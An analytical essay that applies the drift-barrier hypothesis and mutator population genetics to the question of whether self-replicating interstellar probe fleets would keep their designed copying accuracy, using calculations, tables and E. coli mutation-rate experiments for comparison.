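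In general, selection favours a check only if it prevents more harmful errors per copying than the fraction of replication time it uses. This condition is hard to meet in a fleet that already copies accurately. Reducing U from 10^-12 to 10^-13 prevents about one error in a trillion copyings, so in a 500-year build the extra check would have to take less than about 0.015 seconds. Selection would not favour a slower check however large the population was, so the time checking takes can stop accuracy from improving even where drift is negligible.

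Faster replication does not always bring an advantage. In a full system, where units build replacements only as old ones wear out, saving a few hours matters only if two factories race to fill the same vacancy. Engineers could prevent such races by assigning each vacancy to one factory and fixing the completion date. At the expansion front, a line that replicated 0.1% faster would be only about five hops ahead by the time it reached the rim. Selection against checks would be strongest where lines grew exponentially side by side, or where many factories competed for the same space.

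Selection would also act unevenly on a fleet with several layers of checks. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* points out that selection acts on the total error rate, so an improvement in one layer can relax selection on the others. The experiment also showed the reverse, as bacteria that had permanently lost an important repair system evolved lower mutation rates by other means.

Suppose a probe's copier makes one harmful error per copy, and two independent checks each miss one error in a million. Together the checks reduce U to 10^-12. If each check takes 0.1% of the replication time, losing one raises U only to 10^-6, and the harm from the extra errors is far smaller than the benefit of faster replication. Losing both would raise U to 1, which selection would strongly oppose. Where speed mattered, selection would therefore tend to remove one check and keep the other.

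## How designed error rates compare with the floor, and whether they would last

Engineers set a fleet's error rate before launch, while the drift barrier depends on how many units compete afterwards. The barrier can't be much lower than 1/Ne harmful errors per copying, and it is that low only if one change can remove nearly all the remaining errors. For the example fleet, that lower limit is about 10^-3 if selection acts only among the 1,000 units in each system, and 10^-14 if all 10^14 units compete as one population.

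### Designed rates beside the barrier

Engineers usually state accuracy per bit, so a comparison with the barrier needs a conversion:

U = error rate per bit × number of bits × share of errors that do harm

At the rate of 10^-15 per bit that Ellery and Eiben call desirable, each copy of the example fleet's description has about one new error, so U equals the share of errors that are harmful. If a thousandth of the bits matter to survival or replication, U is 10^-3, which is at the local barrier. If a tenth matter, U is 0.1, well above both barriers. U would be below the fleet-wide barrier only if fewer than ten bits in the whole description mattered.

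Majority voting does far better, but the result depends on how long errors accumulate. A factory that relied on voting alone for a thousand years would pass on every error that got through in that time. If it also checked its description against the hash from launch and repaired any faults just before copying, it would pass on only the errors from the day of copying. The table counts errors of every kind, so U would be lower than the figures shown.

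| Method | Errors per copying | Compared with the local barrier (10^-3) | Compared with the fleet-wide barrier (10^-14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-9 per bit | 1 million | Above, unless fewer than one error in a billion does harm | Above |
| 10^-15 per bit | 1 | Above, if more than one error in 1,000 does harm | Above |
| Five copies, 1,000 years of errors | 10^-11 | Below | Above, if more than one error in 1,000 does harm |
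| Five copies, one day of errors | 3 × 10^-17 | Below | Below |
| Seven copies, 1,000 years of errors | 6 × 10^-22 | Below | Below |
| Seven copies, one day of errors | 2 × 10^-27 | Below | Below |

With seven copies, the designed error rate is below even the fleet-wide barrier by a factor of more than ten million. But a shared fault that corrupted one description in a billion would raise the real rate to about 10^-9 per copying, between the two barriers.

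### Why selection would not defend the designed rate

Selection does little to preserve a designed error rate far below the barrier. For a system of 1,000 units, the standard formula for a variant's chance of taking over shows where selection begins to resist mutators. A mutator's chance, relative to that of a variant with no effect, is x/(e^x − 1), where x = 2NeΔU and ΔU is the increase in harmful errors per copying.

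| U after the change, starting from 10^-12 | Mutator's chance of taking over, compared with a neutral variant (Ne = 1,000) |
|---|---|
| 10^-9 | practically the same |
| 10^-4 | 90% |
| 10^-3 | 31% |
| 3 × 10^-3 | 1.5% |
| 10^-2 | 1 in 24 million |

Selection therefore allows U to rise by nine orders of magnitude but strongly resists a further tenfold rise. *Fixation probability of rare nonmutator and evolution of mutation rates* finds that a harmful mutator's chance of taking over falls exponentially as the population grows, and that an antimutator's chance falls to that of a neutral variant as harmful errors become rare. In a very accurate fleet, selection would therefore not restore accuracy after a small loss either.

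A larger Ne would lower the error rate at which selection begins to resist further increases, but selection might not have time to act. If units last a thousand years, a billion years is only a million generations, so selection could hardly affect a mutator that added fewer than 10^-6 harmful errors per copying, even if all 10^14 units competed. Over that period, the fleet-wide barrier of 10^-14 would protect no better than a barrier of 10^-6.

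### How fast accuracy would decay

How quickly mutators spread below the barrier depends on how often they arise. Let m be the chance that a copying produces a mutator too weak for selection to affect. A system of N units makes N copies per generation, so Nm new mutators appear. Each has a 1/N chance of taking over the system by drift:

rate of takeover = Nm × 1/N = m

Population size cancels out of the rate at which mutators take over. *The Population-Genetic Environment* gives the same result for neutral mutations in general. If mutators arise once in a million copyings, one will take over a given system about once in a million generations, whether the system has ten units or ten thousand. Ne does affect how long each takeover takes, which is roughly 2Ne generations in an asexual population.

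Nobody knows what m would be for a probe, but bacteria give a rough idea of how common mutators are among errors. The chapter cites an estimate that about five in every million *E. coli* cell divisions produce a mutator with 20 to 80 times the normal mutation rate. The species has about 0.0008 coding mutations per division, so one such mutator arises for roughly every 160 coding mutations. The next table assumes one mutator for every 100 harmful errors, generations of a thousand years, and systems that exchange no probes.

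| U at launch | Average wait for a mutator to take over a given system | Systems taken over in a billion years, out of 10^11 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-4 | 1 million generations | about 60 billion |
| 10^-6 | 100 million generations | about 1 billion |
| 10^-12 | 10^14 generations | about 1,000 |
| 10^-18 | 10^20 generations | probably none |

Selection would not help preserve copying accuracy in a fleet launched with U at 10^-12, yet only about one system in 100 million would have lost its original accuracy after a billion years.

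Decay speeds up once it starts, because a less accurate copier also produces more mutators. If each mutator raises U tenfold, each wait is a tenth as long as the one before, so the total is:

(1/m) × (1 + 1/10 + 1/100 + …) ≈ 1.11/m

With m at 10^-14, U would take about 1.11 × 10^14 generations to rise from 10^-12 to the local barrier. On average, it would stay at 10^-12 for the first 10^14 of those generations. A long record of accurate copying would therefore be weak evidence that a system would not decay rapidly once the first mutator took over.

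### Counting errors over the life of the fleet

A fleet might avoid this process by never producing an error. If it makes C copies in its lifetime, each with probability p of introducing an error, the expected number of errors is Cp and the chance of having none is (1 − p)^C, or about e^(−Cp). The fleet will therefore probably stay free of errors if Cp is well below one.

If each unit lasts a thousand years, the example fleet's 10^14 units make about 10^20 copyings in a billion years. With one day of errors per copying, five-copy voting would let through about 3,400 errors over that time. Seven-copy voting would let through about 2 × 10^-7, or roughly a one in five million chance of any error in the fleet over the same period.

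An error-correcting code that is good enough for one archive can be inadequate for a fleet. In a discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden calculated that five copies with daily voting would give a petabyte of data a 99.99% chance of lasting a billion years without an error. The example description is only an eighth of a petabyte, but the fleet stores it in 10^14 places, so keeping five copies at each without a hash check would leave about a billion errors.

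Finnveden also suggested keeping five such archives in different places, for a total of 25 copies of every bit. A reader asked whether so much redundancy would put a civilisation at a disadvantage against its rivals. Finnveden replied that storing all data this way would take a lot of resources, but storing a few crucial files would not. A probe's description would be one of those files, and going from five copies to seven would add 250 terabytes per unit.

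Few of the errors that do occur matter to the barrier. If a thousandth of the 3,400 errors do harm, the fleet has about three harmful errors in a billion years. If one in 100 of those creates a mutator, the chance of any mutator arising is about 3%. Without the hash check, five-copy voting would produce about 12,000 mutators, and about a dozen of them would take over their systems by drift.

For a fleet of isolated systems that lasts a billion years, these calculations give three regimes.

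| Errors | What happens to copying accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 10^-20 errors of any kind per copying | No mutants are likely to arise, so the designed rate lasts and the barrier has no effect. |
| More than that, but with U well below 10^-3 | Rare mutants arise and may spread by drift. Selection does not defend the designed rate, but most systems may keep it for lack of mutators. |
| U near or above 10^-3 | Mutators, antimutators, selection and drift settle into the usual balance, and the designed rate eventually stops mattering. |

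A fleet that lasts longer or makes more copies than its engineers planned for can go from having no mutants to having rare ones without any loss of quality.

Filling the galaxy takes only a millionth of the copies that the fleet makes in a billion years, so nearly all errors would arise after settlement, too late to spread by gene surfing.

### How one failed check could lead to others

The decay calculation used mutators that raise U by a constant factor, but the failure of a major check could raise it much more. If a copier makes one harmful error per copy, voting misses one error in a billion, and a final inspection misses one in a thousand of the errors that get past voting, then U is 10^-12.

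If a line loses the inspection, U rises to 10^-9. Another mutator would then need about 10^11 generations to take over the system, so further change is unlikely. If the line loses voting instead, U rises to 10^-3. Selection only partly resists this change, since the mutator is still about 31% as likely as a neutral variant to take over.

A system with U at 10^-3 would deteriorate much sooner. Its 1,000 units would together produce about one harmful error per generation and a new mutator every 100 generations. Errors that each reduced replication by much less than 0.1% would build up with almost no selection against them, and a typical line could collect as many as 100 of them in 100,000 generations.

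Eventually a line would lose the inspection too, which would raise its U to 1. Selection would normally remove that line, because its neighbours would copy a thousand times more accurately. However, if the line first sent a probe to an empty system, every unit there would inherit the broken copier, and there would be no better neighbours to replace them. If each error reduced the line's new settlements by 1%, it could then stop growing within about 70 copyings.

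Engineers could make this chain of failures less likely by spreading protection over several checks of similar strength. Four independent checks that each missed one error in a thousand would give the same starting U of 10^-12. Losing any one of them would raise U only to 10^-9, which is still far too low for further mutators to arise quickly.

Adding layers has its own drawback, because it relaxes selection on the parts they protect. In *Maladaptation and the Paradox of Robustness in Evolution*, Frank (2007) argues that organisms may therefore accumulate protective layers over time, while parts that need fewer resources but work less well replace the ones underneath. *Evolutionary design of regulatory control. II* (Frank, 2019) extends the argument to error-correcting feedback, which measures a system's output and adjusts it.

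A probe's memory chips could be vulnerable to this. With seven copies voting, a probe whose chips flipped bits 100 times as often as they should would work as well as any other, so selection would not act against it. But its rate of uncorrected errors would be 100 million times higher, or about 6 × 10^-14 per copying over a thousand years. The chips' design could evolve this way only if some errors had already entered the description. In a fleet with no such errors, poorer chips could spread only through manufacturing flaws that factories passed on to their copies.

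### How quickly accuracy changes in bacteria

Experiments with bacteria show how fast a copying error rate can change when mutators are plentiful. For *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum*, researchers grew *E. coli* in flasks for 1,000 days. Half the populations started from an ordinary strain and half from a strain without mismatch repair, a system that corrects copying errors. The ordinary strain began with 3.5 × 10^-10 single-letter mutations per site per generation, and the other strain began with about 70 times as many.

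In three of the treatments, the researchers moved a fixed share of the cells to fresh broth each day. Smaller transfers meant tighter bottlenecks and a lower effective population size (Ne). The researchers then measured mutation rates with mutation-accumulation lines.

| Share of cells transferred daily | Ne | Generations in 1,000 days | Single-letter mutation rate, ordinary strain | Single-letter mutation rate, strain without mismatch repair |
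|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.5 billion | 3,300 | no significant change | no significant change |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7.5 million | 13,300 | rose 1.3-fold | fell 17% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1,300 | 23,300 | rose 1.5-fold | fell 42% |

The smallest transfers gave an Ne close to that of a single system in the example fleet, and their results fit the drift barrier well. *E. coli* has about 4.6 million DNA sites, so the 1.5-fold rise added about 0.0008 mutations per generation. That is about 1/Ne, and only some of those would be harmful, so selection would barely have opposed the rise. In the strain without mismatch repair, the fall prevented about 0.046 mutations per generation. Even if only a tenth of those were harmful, the advantage was about six times 1/Ne.

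The middle treatment is harder to explain by drift. A 1.3-fold rise added about 0.0005 mutations per generation, thousands of times more than 1/Ne. Selection may not have had time to act, because a disadvantage of that size takes at least 2,000 generations to have much effect, and longer if few of the mutations are harmful. The paper also suggests that mutators may have spread along with helpful mutations. The effect of Ne alone is uncertain because the treatments also differed in number of generations, and the researchers measured only two populations for each combination of strain and transfer size.

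The largest change in mutation rate had little to do with drift. In another treatment, the researchers replaced the broth only every ten days, so the bacteria repeatedly ran short of food. The ordinary strain's average single-letter mutation rate rose 121-fold. Variants that disabled mismatch repair appeared in all four populations, and the researchers first detected them after only 59 to 99 generations. When they replaced the broth every 100 days, the rate rose little or not at all, although Ne was probably even lower. The researchers attribute the 121-fold increase to mutators spreading along with helpful mutations. Theory predicts that this happens most when conditions change at an intermediate pace.

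The paper also responds to Liu and Zhang, who had concluded from their yeast experiment that the drift-barrier hypothesis was false. It argues that the hypothesis predicts mutation rates that fluctuate severalfold around the barrier, so finding some higher and some lower rates does not refute it. It adds that Liu and Zhang's yeast had accumulated mutations while a repair gene was switched off, which produces a different mix of mutations from the one in nature. The argument about fluctuation is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, since a moderate change in either direction would be consistent with it.

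Singh, Hyun and Sniegowski (2017), in *Evolution of mutation rates in hypermutable populations of Escherichia coli*, used much tighter bottlenecks. They started 40 populations from a strain with defective mismatch repair and proofreading, which mutated up to 4,500 times as fast as normal and may have had as many as 0.9 mutations affecting fitness per genome per generation. They restarted each population from a single cell every day for 50 days, or about 1,250 generations, which gave an Ne of about 12.

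Eleven of the populations died out. The mutation rate had risen significantly in every extinct population that Singh and colleagues could test with the antibiotic streptomycin. It had fallen significantly in 19 of the 27 survivors they tested with another antibiotic. The researchers had not expected such consistent changes, because an Ne of 12 makes selection very weak against mutations that reduce fitness by much less than 8%.

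The very high starting rate probably explains the falls. With U at 0.9, an antimutator that halved the rate would eventually have an advantage of about 45%, far above the 8% threshold. Singh and colleagues also suggest that the advantage grows as accumulated damage brings a population close to extinction. They could not tell whether the rises came from mutators spreading with helpful mutations or building up by chance.

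For probes, this suggests that even a chain of single founders could sometimes recover accuracy if it copied extremely badly. It does not suggest that a chain whose U had risen from 10^-12 to 10^-6 could recover, because reversing that change would give an advantage of only one in a million.

Bacterial mutation rates can also rise and fall quickly. *Adaptive tuning of mutation rates allows fast response to lethal stress* reports that *E. coli* repeatedly evolved high mutation rates when exposed to large amounts of ethanol, and that the rates fell again once the cells had adapted. *Antimutator and Mutational Spectrum Effects Can Combine to Reduce Evolutionary Potential* describes an *E. coli* strain that mutates less because it lacks a single gene, *nudJ*, though it cannot grow to such high densities. Bacteria therefore have unused ways to copy more accurately, while a well-designed probe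 might have fewer ways to recover from a rise in its error rate.

The comparison is limited mainly by how many errors bacteria start with. A flask in the 1,000-day experiment held about 10^10 cells. At five strong mutators per million divisions, growing that many cells from a small transfer would produce about 50,000 new mutators every day. Selection and drift always had mutators to act on, so the experiments show what happens to mutators once they exist. In a system of 1,000 probes with U at 10^-12 and one mutator per 100 harmful errors, the first mutator would take about 10^14 years to appear, roughly 7,000 times the present age of the universe.
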